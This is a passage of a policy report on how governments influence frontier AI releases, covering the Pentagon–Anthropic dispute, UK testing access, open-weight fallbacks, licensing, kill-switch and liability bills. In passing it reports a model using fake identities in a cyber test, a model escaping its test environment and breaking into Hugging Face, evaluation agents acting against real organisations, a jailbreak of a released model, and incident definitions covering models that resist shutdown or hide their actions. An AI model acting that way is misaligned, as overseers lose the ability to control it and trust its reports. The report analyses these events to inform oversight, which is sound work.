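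The evidence before Lin undermines the claim that Anthropic could switch off an installed model. A model could still refuse an order because of its training, and no test can cover every situation in a war. But that risk exists with any developer's model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other "black box" models. The Pentagon can reduce the risk by testing for refusals and keeping a second model ready.

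Even a supplier that can't switch off its model can leave the military with an ageing version, while opponents improve theirs, by declining to renew a contract or provide the next model. The usual protection is a long notice period. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

The case for letting suppliers refuse is strongest when they know something the buyer does not. Anthropic had trained and tested Claude, so its warning about autonomous weapons was useful technical evidence, whatever one thinks of its moral views. If developers expect to be punished for such warnings, they have a reason not to disclose a model's failures. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Lin's court that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about AI risks.

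One reply is that a company can disclose a weakness and still let the military decide whether to accept it. This is reasonable for autonomous weapons, because the Pentagon can run its own tests and its own forces bear some of the risk. It is less reasonable for surveillance, where the people at risk are citizens who may never learn they were watched. Anthropic's claim that the law has fallen behind also matters more for surveillance, because a promise to use the model lawfully offers little protection if the law does not yet cover what the model makes possible.

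A workable contract could treat weapons and surveillance differently. For weapons, the developer could state which uses it has tested and which it considers unsafe, and the Pentagon could accept responsibility in writing for any use beyond those limits. For surveillance, the contract could define the banned activity precisely and let an inspector outside the unit using the model examine the logs. Both sides could also agree in advance that the military may keep the delivered version for a fixed period after their relationship ends. Neither side would then need to call the other about the terms during an operation.

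### Barring Claude while seeking Mythos

A month after the designation, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the government wanted it for cyber defence. Anthropic had briefed senior officials at several agencies before the announcement and later gave government partners access. On 17 April Amodei discussed possible cooperation with senior White House officials. According to news reports cited in Lin's order, the NSA and NASA had begun deploying the model and the White House budget office was preparing rules for wider use.

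Some of this is consistent with the ban. Lin had already blocked Trump's government-wide order, and the FASCSA exclusion applied to the Pentagon's purchases, so NASA could use the model. The NSA's case is harder to explain because the agency is part of the Defense Department.

The two kinds of work also carry different risks. If Mythos Preview refuses to examine a piece of code, an analyst can try another model, and if it reports a false flaw, someone can check the result. But if a weapon fails in combat, there may be no chance to correct the failure. Anthropic's two exclusions hardly affect the search for software flaws, so the government could want Mythos Preview for that work and still object to the terms for weapons.

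However, this explanation fits only the argument that Anthropic's restrictions made Claude unreliable in combat. Michael's memorandum also called Anthropic a "hostile party" whose model might contain backdoors. An agency that believed this would have had even more reason to keep Mythos Preview off its computers, because a model that searches for flaws collects information about weak points in the defences. Lin concluded that the talks over Mythos were inconsistent with any real fear of sabotage.

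The government may also have accepted a risk it still considered real because it wanted Mythos Preview so much. Agencies sometimes buy from suppliers they distrust when nobody else sells what they need. But they would normally add precautions, such as running the model on isolated computers, and the government gave Lin no evidence explaining why it was seeking the company's help.

The Pentagon could have avoided most of this conflict by buying Mythos Preview under a separate contract for cyber defence and not using Claude in weapons and surveillance systems. It would still have been free to choose a vendor for combat, without calling Anthropic a saboteur. Section 3252 required Hegseth to consider narrower measures of this kind before making the designation.

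## Sharing models with foreign governments and customers

A foreign organisation that wants an American frontier model needs the developer to agree and the US government not to object. Government testers want the model before launch, with the safeguards off, to test its capabilities, while banks and power companies want to use the finished product.

US officials began to influence both decisions during 2026. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relayed a CNBC report that the partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak now needed government approval. The White House called participation voluntary. In November, Anthropic invited organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for Mythos 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), but US officials help review applications for the most permissive cyber tier. Foreign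 applicants cannot read any rules that the August framework may have about them.

### The dispute over British testing

*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that UK AISI had tested Anthropic's models before release until September 2026, when the company excluded it for the first time. Anthropic gave no reason. *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (IBTimes UK, 2026) notes that the institute had earlier caught Mythos 5 using fake identities in a cyber test. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid further scrutiny, but the exclusion is also consistent with its statement that only some US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 and that it was working with the government to admit international partners.

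On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep their new models from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. Stan (2026) writes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

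Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the White House wanted to be sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. That is a good reason to delay giving a model to thousands of foreign companies, but a weaker reason to delay giving it to a tester, which does not pass the model on. Test access carries some risk, since UK AISI's own agents once acted against real organisations during an evaluation, but US testers run the same kind of risk.

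A senior official also told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A constant policy is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's earlier access, unless US agencies had always gone first and finished in time for the British to test before launch.

If US agencies test a model first and use all 30 days of a review, a second tester has no time left before the model reaches its first partners. UK AISI has found weaknesses in safeguards within hours, and it publishes much more than its American counterpart. The two governments could test at the same time and agree that Washington sees the British results first. US agencies would then get the same warning as if they had gone first, and the second check would still happen.

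Britain responded mainly in private. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied the White House, and on 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had restored the institute's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately commented (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*). Nobody has published the terms, so it is unclear whether US agencies still get access first.

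On 1 December the AI Security Institute published results for OpenAI's newest model in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The institute had tested the model with cyber safeguards disabled, which an ordinary customer could not do. Britain has therefore regained special access to at least one company's models, though not necessarily before launch.

The dispute did not make British ministers more deferential. Butcher reported that Narayan was about to say in a speech that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's former chief scientist, told the Guardian that the companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If Irving is right, a government could choose carefully which allies may test a model and still lose the weights to a hostile country.

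### Dependence seen from abroad

The June shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had already alarmed foreign governments. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), of the University of Surrey in England, developed that worry into a general argument about countries that do not produce frontier models.

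There is evidence that AI matters in cyber conflict. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent against about 30 organisations. The model did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, though only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that the best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best one 18 months earlier, and that a full attempt cost about £65.

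Defenders will therefore want strong models too, but the June order showed that another government can cut off access to them within hours. Attackers are less exposed because they can download open-weight models or open accounts under false names, so a country could lose a model it uses for defence and still be attacked with a similar one. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to frontier models is becoming part of national defence, and that most countries should seek reliable access and a fallback instead of trying to train their own.

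The June order showed that access can be withdrawn, but how much a withdrawal hurts is less certain. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that basic failings, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, still account for most successful intrusions. Older models kept running during the 19 days that Fable 5 was offline. Foreigners also benefit when American vendors use a restricted model to fix their products, because a French hospital can install the same browser update as an American one.

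The hospital is worse off if it relies on French software that nobody has searched with the better model. In Mosk's study, the gains from access built up over months, so a long exclusion from a restricted release probably does more harm than a short shutdown of a public model.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier models with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia revived GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars, because American assurances were never fully credible. The comparison explains why allies might want their own models, but it understates the difficulty, because a frontier model falls behind within months while a navigation satellite stays useful for years.

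### The price of each remedy

The table combines Woodward and Rogoyski's cost estimates with UK AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber skill.

| Remedy | Rough cost | Capability gap | Who could still interfere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a national frontier model | $1–3 billion per model by late 2027, plus $3–5 billion for a computing cluster | None if it succeeds, which is unlikely | Foreign chip suppliers |
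| Run open-weight models at home | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Four to seven months | Nobody, for weights already stored |
| Secure access by treaty or contract | Little money, but political concessions | None while access lasts | The US government |

If recent trends hold, a country that trains a national model to match last year's best would spend about a tenth of what the leader now spends on a final training run (1 ÷ (3.5 × 2.8)). The cost of that run for a frontier model has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020. Better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance every eight months, which cuts it by a factor of about 2.8 a year. But the national model would be a year behind, and the country could download one that is four to seven months behind for free. Training its own would also require the leaders' know-how.

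Even rich countries are far from independent in AI. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024 and still depends on American chips. The European Union wants four or five sites with about 100,000 processors each, while SpaceXAI's largest cluster has 550,000. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, and a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. A British group is using Isambard-AI to train an open-weight national model. Such a model may serve local languages or specialised public services well, but it won't replace Mythos.

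A government can run open-weight models on its own computers without anyone's permission, but it needs enough hardware. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI accelerators for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Woodward and Rogoyski advise storing the weights locally, since a hosting service can close, and regularly practising the switch away from a foreign model.

The paper's evidence on the capability gap dates from July, when Kimi K3 was far behind the best closed models at writing browser exploits. In August, GLM-5.3 did nearly as well at this task as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced four months earlier. The fallback is therefore better than the paper suggests, although American developers have since released stronger models.

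A contract can require the developer to give notice before it withdraws a model and to help the customer move to another. It cannot protect the customer from an order like the one the US government gave Anthropic in June, which the developer has to obey at once. Buying from two American developers gives only limited protection, since the government restricted OpenAI's next model within two weeks of that order. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend using suppliers in different countries and keeping an open-weight model as an additional backup.

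Only the US government can promise that it will not cut access. Woodward and Rogoyski want published criteria, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies when access fails. Foreign governments must make concessions in return for such promises, as the Emirates did by accepting American export conditions and limits on working with China. Informal access is fragile. Britain, a close ally, lost it without a public rule and regained it through lobbying, about a month after the press first reported the loss.

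The US government is unlikely to agree to give up its power to act in an emergency. It could more plausibly agree in advance on a list of foreign hospitals, network operators and response teams that would keep access during a shutdown. The Commerce Department drew up a similar list of US organisations in June, but doing so took two weeks.

For most countries, the best choice is to negotiate for access and keep a tested open-weight model in reserve. The reserve costs far less than a national frontier model and works even if the negotiations fail. Woodward and Rogoyski add that a poor country will almost certainly get more protection from spending on basic security than from training a model. The US government similarly told its own national-security agencies in a June memorandum to use diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

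### How China, the EU and Britain take part

Other governments also influence releases, though mostly for different reasons.

| | Before release | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| China | Providers of many public AI services must pass a security assessment and register | Officials can suspend a service |
| European Union | Developers of the largest models must notify the European Commission, test the models and reduce serious risks | The Commission can run its own tests, order a withdrawal and impose fines |
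| Britain | Developers may let UK AISI test their models | UK AISI can publish what it finds |

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (2023) apply to services offered to the public in mainland China that could influence public opinion. Political control is a large part of their purpose. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set of permitted ones. A model could pass that test and still be excellent at writing exploits. The measures do not cover companies that offer nothing to the Chinese public, so these companies need not register under them before supplying foreigners.

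In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). A company would need permission to install a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or an API. The American order of June, by contrast, treated a foreigner's use of a hosted model as an export.

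The Chinese draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for future open-source exports. China's commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) explains that companies must still register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. A country that relies on Chinese open-weight models can keep the copies it has, but Beijing may not always allow later versions to be exported.

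The EU has the strongest written powers. Its AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, including with simulated attacks, and it must reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The developer does not need the Commission's approval to launch the model.

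The Commission was due to gain enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. Those powers let it demand information and access for its own tests, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers' duties also cover the largest open-weight models, which the US review framework leaves out. But the Commission cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

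The Act would not have helped Europeans in June, because the Commission can use it to remove a dangerous model from the European market but not to make an American company supply a model. A developer can also avoid the Act's duties by keeping a model out of Europe, so European officials may know least about the models that European companies cannot get.

Britain cannot require a model to be tested or stop its release. UK AISI gets access because developers value its work. This has worked well, but the September dispute showed that a developer's willingness to share is not enough if the US government objects. The planned changes to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would, according to Butcher, make infrastructure operators report AI-related breaches, but they would not give UK AISI any right to test.

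### The limit set by open-weight models

A government that keeps a closed model from foreigners delays them by only a few months, until they can download an equally capable model. After that, excluding a British bank, for example, no longer keeps those capabilities from attackers, and it gives the bank a reason to use a Chinese model.

American companies already use Chinese open-weight models. A report of 20 November by the Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026). The models are cheap, easy to adapt and good enough for much of the work. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a survey of founders backed by the investor Y Combinator, in which nearly half of the companies that replied ran most of their live products on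 open-weight models. They are probably not typical, since young software companies have more reason than most to keep costs down.

The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. A ban could protect a power company from hidden faults in a model, or from relying on updates that China might stop, but it would not stop criminals from using the same model to attack the company.

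The Little Tech Association, which represents start-ups, had proposed a narrower rule in July on behalf of 179 founders and companies. It accepted stricter requirements for models used in government and critical infrastructure if a company under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction develops, controls or remotely operates them. It wanted to exempt public weights that an American company runs on its own machines, unless the foreign company keeps some control or can see the data. This distinction is sensible for privacy and continuity, but it offers less protection against hidden behaviour, because a fault learned in training stays in the weights wherever they run.

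Two days later Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued in a joint statement that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The leading closed-model developers did not sign it at first, and OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington that week. Both sides had a financial interest. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, while OpenAI and Anthropic lose customers to free alternatives.

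Governments retain some influence over how people use open-weight models, because the largest ones need so much hardware that most customers reach them through a cloud provider, which can keep logs and limit use. These controls would catch careless users and raise costs for small criminal groups, but a state's hackers can run the model on their own machines and remove its safeguards by retraining it.

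### The Paris Call and the UN proposal

No state can close that gap alone, which is one reason to seek common rules. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to have outside testing done "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026).

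The Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. A company that decides outside testing is not appropriate for its next model can skip the test and still claim to have kept its commitment. The shared alerts could be more useful, because companies may learn of weaknesses in their own models when another company's model is jailbroken or escapes a test environment. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so the Call does not restrain the two governments that control the leading models.

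Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026) reported that on 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. The proposal is not binding. Governments would have to accept any duties themselves, and an overseer could inspect an American or Chinese developer only if its government agreed.

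Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and Butcher reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham has promised to use it to pursue common AI safety standards. The United States and China both belong to the G20, but it works by consensus, and President Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves. An agreement on when a government may cut off an ally's hospitals from AI models, and how much warning it must give, might be easier to reach than common standards because it would not require Washington to regulate its developers.

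## Making the state's part in release decisions lawful and accountable

In 2026 US officials delayed one frontier model, shut down two others and helped choose who could use several more. Congress had not written a law for any of these decisions. Some of them may have been right, but a company or customer harmed by a wrong one needs a way to find out why officials made it and to get it corrected.

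### A checklist for a fair decision

Before officials delay, limit or allow a release, they should be able to answer yes to these questions:

1. Does a law give them the power to decide? An executive order directs officials, but it cannot by itself place duties on a private company.
2. Have they published the standard? It should state what kind of harm and what level of ability would lead them to act.
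3. Is there a deadline, and a rule for what happens if they miss it? If silence counts as approval, an agency can't block a model by doing nothing, but an understaffed agency might let a dangerous model through.
4. Will they give the company written reasons before the decision takes effect, or soon afterwards in an emergency? In the supply-chain dispute, a judge found that notice might have cleared up a basic error about what Anthropic could do to an installed model.
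5. Can the company appeal to someone who did not make the decision, and get an answer while it still matters?
6. Would they treat a competitor's model the same way if it had the same abilities and weaknesses?
7. Can they protect secrets, including the developer's designs and the state's own methods? A judge can read classified evidence in private, so secrecy is not a good reason to refuse an appeal.

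The table applies the checklist to the voluntary review, the June export-control letter and a licence that Congress might create.

| | Voluntary review | Export-control letter | Licence created by statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Executive order and the developer's consent | Export law, on a disputed reading | Act of Congress |
| Published standard | No | No | Possible, after public comment |
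| Deadline | 30 days for government access, none for the partner stage | None known | Possible, with a rule for missed deadlines |
| Reasons | Officials share assessments "as appropriate" | No details, according to Anthropic | Possible |
| Appeal | None | To a subordinate of the official who signed, with little court review | Possible, to a court |
| Equal treatment | Leaves out open models and developers that decline | Applied to one company | Possible for every model above the threshold |
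| Protection of secrets | Promised, on terms to be negotiated | Letter required no disclosure of secrets | Possible |

The last column makes licensing look better than it should, because it describes a law Congress could write, while the other columns describe what officials have done. A badly drafted licensing law could also fail most of these tests.

The voluntary review is weakest on appeals. Section 3 of the executive order disclaims any mandatory licence, but under Section 5, as printed in the Federal Register, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. Most executive orders contain such a clause. Because of it, if officials treated the review as compulsory, a developer could not sue them for breaking the order and would have to sue under another law.

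### Is the voluntary review voluntary?

A developer can legally release a model without review, but the government that asks to review it also buys AI services, investigates companies and can restrict their exports. In June it imposed export controls on Fable 5 after Anthropic declined to withdraw the model, and within two weeks OpenAI had agreed to limit GPT-5.6. Critics call this licensing without a law, meaning that a company cannot safely refuse and that nobody has written down what it must do to get approval.

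Developers can also face pressure from outside the government to have their models reviewed. Ropes & Gray warned that when most of an industry joins a voluntary scheme, the scheme tends to become a standard of care. If criminals used an unreviewed model to rob a bank, the bank's lawyers could argue that a careful developer would have had the model reviewed, as its competitors did.

Defenders of voluntary review reply that it is quick and adaptable and gives the government no veto. Loesel (2026), of the James Madison Institute, a think tank, argued in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that developers could give CAISI new models a few weeks before launch without new legislation, and preferred this to required government sign-off. Speed is a real advantage. The White House had its framework about two months after the order, and officials can change the tests whenever models improve,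 whereas Congress might need years to amend a threshold.

The reply works for most models, because a developer can probably decline review of a model that doesn't alarm officials and face only a few awkward questions. When a model alarms them, the review works much like a temporary licence, because the developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. The lack of a formal veto then matters less than it seems, and the developer doesn't get the written reasons or the appeal that a real licence could provide.

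Officials could make it safer for developers to decline a review, and they needn't wait for Congress to do so. They could promise in writing that declining will not affect contracts or investigations, and keep the staff who test models apart from those who buy them. They could also publish the rules. When the White House met developers in August, OpenAI's Chris Lehane, who supported the plan, hoped for a national framework "with defined criteria, timelines", according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, criticized the plan but was asking for much the same thing. He objected that the country couldn't regulate such important technology with "secret, voluntary rules".

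### Licensing before release

Under a licensing law, a developer may not release a covered model until a regulator approves it. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced such a bill, the MONITOR Act, on 3 December (Targeted News Service). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that independent organisations would check the models and a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the system. They think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

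The best reason to require a licence is that some harms are irreversible, so someone must be able to block a release before it happens. A developer earns all the revenue from an early release but bears only part of the damage if the model helps criminals shut down a power grid. A licence could also cover open-weight models, which the current review leaves out.

One objection to requiring a licence before release is that defenders would get better models later. UK AISI put closed models' lead over open-weight ones in cyber skill at four to seven months, so a 30-day wait for a licence would use up between a seventh and a quarter of it. Defenders could otherwise spend those 30 days repairing software with the better model. Regulators could reduce the harm from delay by letting selected defenders use the model while its licence is under review.

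Opponents also fear capture, in which large companies shape the rules to suit themselves. *Fable's Return and Fallout* questions whether governments should intervene at all, because they might let only a few models through, and asks for a "predictable process" if governments do intervene. Large companies gain even if they don't shape the rules. If getting a licence costs $20 million in testing, lawyers and secure buildings, that is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company earning $10 billion and 20 per cent for one earning $100 million. The government could pay for the tests, which would help small developers at taxpayers' expense.

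Loesel worries most about political pressure on models' answers. China started in 2022 by requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms. Loesel describes how regulators later withheld approval of AI services until they found a model's answers ideologically acceptable. An American administration might similarly start by asking for safeguards against cyber weapons and later ask why a model's answers conflict with federal policy.

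This danger comes from the power to hold up a sale, which American officials already have in practice. They can make a political demand in a phone call that delays a launch as easily as they can through a licence, and the call leaves less of a record. A statute could let officials intervene only over specified dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, forbid conditions on lawful speech, and let courts strike down any such conditions that officials impose. A determined president could still apply pressure in private, but the company could take its complaint to court.

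### Safety plans, incident reports and audits

California, New York and Illinois chose a lighter method, requiring large developers to publish a plan for handling severe risks and to tell the state when something goes seriously wrong. The table draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties |
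|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

These laws don't make developers wait for an official's approval, so they cause little delay and give politicians little control over a model's output. They also leave a public record, so if a company promises to test every model for cyber capabilities and doesn't test one, a regulator can cite that promise.

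The weakness is that each developer writes the plan it must follow, so one with a vague plan may find it easier to comply than one with a strict plan. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company large enough to owe these duties. Audits help if the auditor is willing to lose the client. An early federal draft would have had CAISI license the auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, so a lenient auditor would have risked losing its licence.

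The definitions also fit cyber risk badly. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that California and New York count a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause the deaths, injuries or damage. The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) set the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, again from one incident. If criminals used a model in 200 separate ransomware attacks that cost $10 million each, the total would be $2 billion, but no single attack would come near the threshold.

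The two state laws mostly require developers to report incidents involving actual harm, although they also cover a model that deceives its developer. Amazon's discovery of a Fable 5 jailbreak caused no known harm, so Anthropic probably would not have had to report it. A useful reporting law for cyber risk would cover serious jailbreaks and set a deadline closer to New York's three days than to California's fifteen.

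### A duty to be able to switch a model off

In July, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, responded on 23 July with the AI Kill Switch Act (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

The bill would make large developers keep the technical means to stop a model, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. After a "covered incident", the homeland security secretary could order a developer to use those means, in proportion to the danger. When writing its rules, the government would have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. A company that disobeyed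 an emergency order could owe up to $20 million a day. Defying an order for 19 days, as long as Fable 5 was offline, would cost up to $380 million.

U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) also sets out an appeal. If officials had used it for the June order, the timetable would have looked like this:

- Friday 12 June, 5:21 p.m.: the order takes effect.
- Sunday 14 June, 5:21 p.m.: last moment to ask the secretary to reconsider. The order stays in force meanwhile.
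- Friday 19 June: last day for an answer to a request made on the Sunday. If none comes, the secretary counts as having refused.
- Tuesday 11 August: last day to ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order.

Anthropic had no such timetable in June. Even with one, the secretary would be reviewing the department's own order, the court would have no deadline, and the order would have no expiry date. If the order lapsed after two weeks unless a judge extended it, the government would have to show that the danger was real to keep it in force.

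The bill would probably not have covered the June dispute. It lets the secretary act only after an incident "has occurred", and the listed incidents involve a model resisting shutdown, hiding what it does, pursuing goals nobody gave it, or acting in unintended ways that kill at least ten people or cause $100 million in damage. A customer getting past a safeguard does not count as an incident unless serious harm follows.

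The definition might not cover the Hugging Face break-in either, because it excludes anything that happens during structured testing. Officials could argue that the test ended when the model escaped, but the sponsors should not leave that to a judge. The definition is otherwise very broad. A model that ignores an instruction in a "high-stakes context" could count as out of control even if no one is hurt.

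Supporters have a strong practical argument, since a company that can't stop its own model quickly can't promise that the model is safe. The main objection is about who would hold the power. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* pointed out that the Trump administration would decide when to use it. But the administration has already shut down two models under export law, with fewer limits than this bill would impose. The duty also applies only to companies that offer models through a hosted service or something similar, so it would not cover open-weight copies on other people's machines.

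### Liability after harm

A government could also let developers release what they like and make them pay for any damage that results. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act. It would class AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers and the businesses that deploy them (Faegre Drinker, 2025).

Liability avoids most of the problems of licensing. No official can delay a launch or ask for a model to answer political questions differently, and the developer, which knows its model best, decides how much testing is worth paying for. Liability also rewards safety work that no regulator thought to require.

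Liability works poorly for the cases that worry governments most. A company worth $10 billion can lose no more than that, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no more reason to prevent a $100 billion disaster than a $10 billion one. Victims would also struggle to prove their case. A hospital hit by ransomware would have to show which model wrote the attack, perhaps months after the developer had deleted its logs, which it keeps for 30 days, and the developer would blame the criminal. Compulsory insurance would help with the first problem, but only if insurers were willing to sell it.

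Liability is more promising when a model causes harm by itself, as at Hugging Face, because there is no criminal customer to blame. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House bill, would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

### The October task force

President Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. It is meant to carry out an AI safety accord that the White House reached with six frontier developers in September, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", which presumably means that a developer can break it without breaking the law.

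Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which investigates companies for deceiving consumers and restricting competition, would help lead it. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the task force would consult consumers, religious organisations and infrastructure companies as well as AI developers.

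Another of the task force's leaders is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who called Anthropic a "hostile party" in the supply-chain memorandum. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), his job is to build the system through which developers warn the government about hacks, jailbreaks and other failures. Anthropic would therefore report its worst failures to a system run by an official who had tried to exclude it from government work. The task force's leaders also warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Companies would report more openly if the government promised not to use the reports in contract disputes, and if a body such as CAISI received them.

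The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. At that first meeting it commissioned a report from the president's science advisers. Members did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Stan. By early December the task force had nonetheless told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. The auditors may do useful work, but the deadline, like the voluntary review, has no law behind it, so a developer cannot tell what will happen if it doesn't comply.

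Daws also reports that Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards. Such a body could move quickly and would understand the technology. It would also let six companies write rules for their smaller competitors, so it would need outside members and a public process for objections.

### When developers agree to slow down

Developers that cooperate on safety also face a legal risk. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier. According to the office of Rep. Whitesides, the statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development.

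On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting an AI slowdown, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026). An agreement among competitors to improve their products more slowly can harm customers, just as an agreement on prices does.

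Public statements alone look like a weak basis for the suit. Antitrust law punishes agreements, and four executives can hold the same opinion without agreeing to act on it. American courts also generally protect companies that jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition. The companies would face more legal risk if they had privately promised each other to hold back particular models.

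That makes the suit relevant to the White House accord and to any standards body that grows out of it. Informal encouragement from officials generally doesn't excuse an agreement that antitrust law forbids, whereas a company that obeys a statute is not colluding. Anthropic's chief executive asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's said safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reported that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could say, for example, that companies may share details of a jailbreak but not their launch dates.

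### The bills and the new Congress

Federal proposals became much stricter in six months. In early June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required safety plans and incident reports and given CAISI a permanent legal basis and $100 million a year, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). In return, it would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years.

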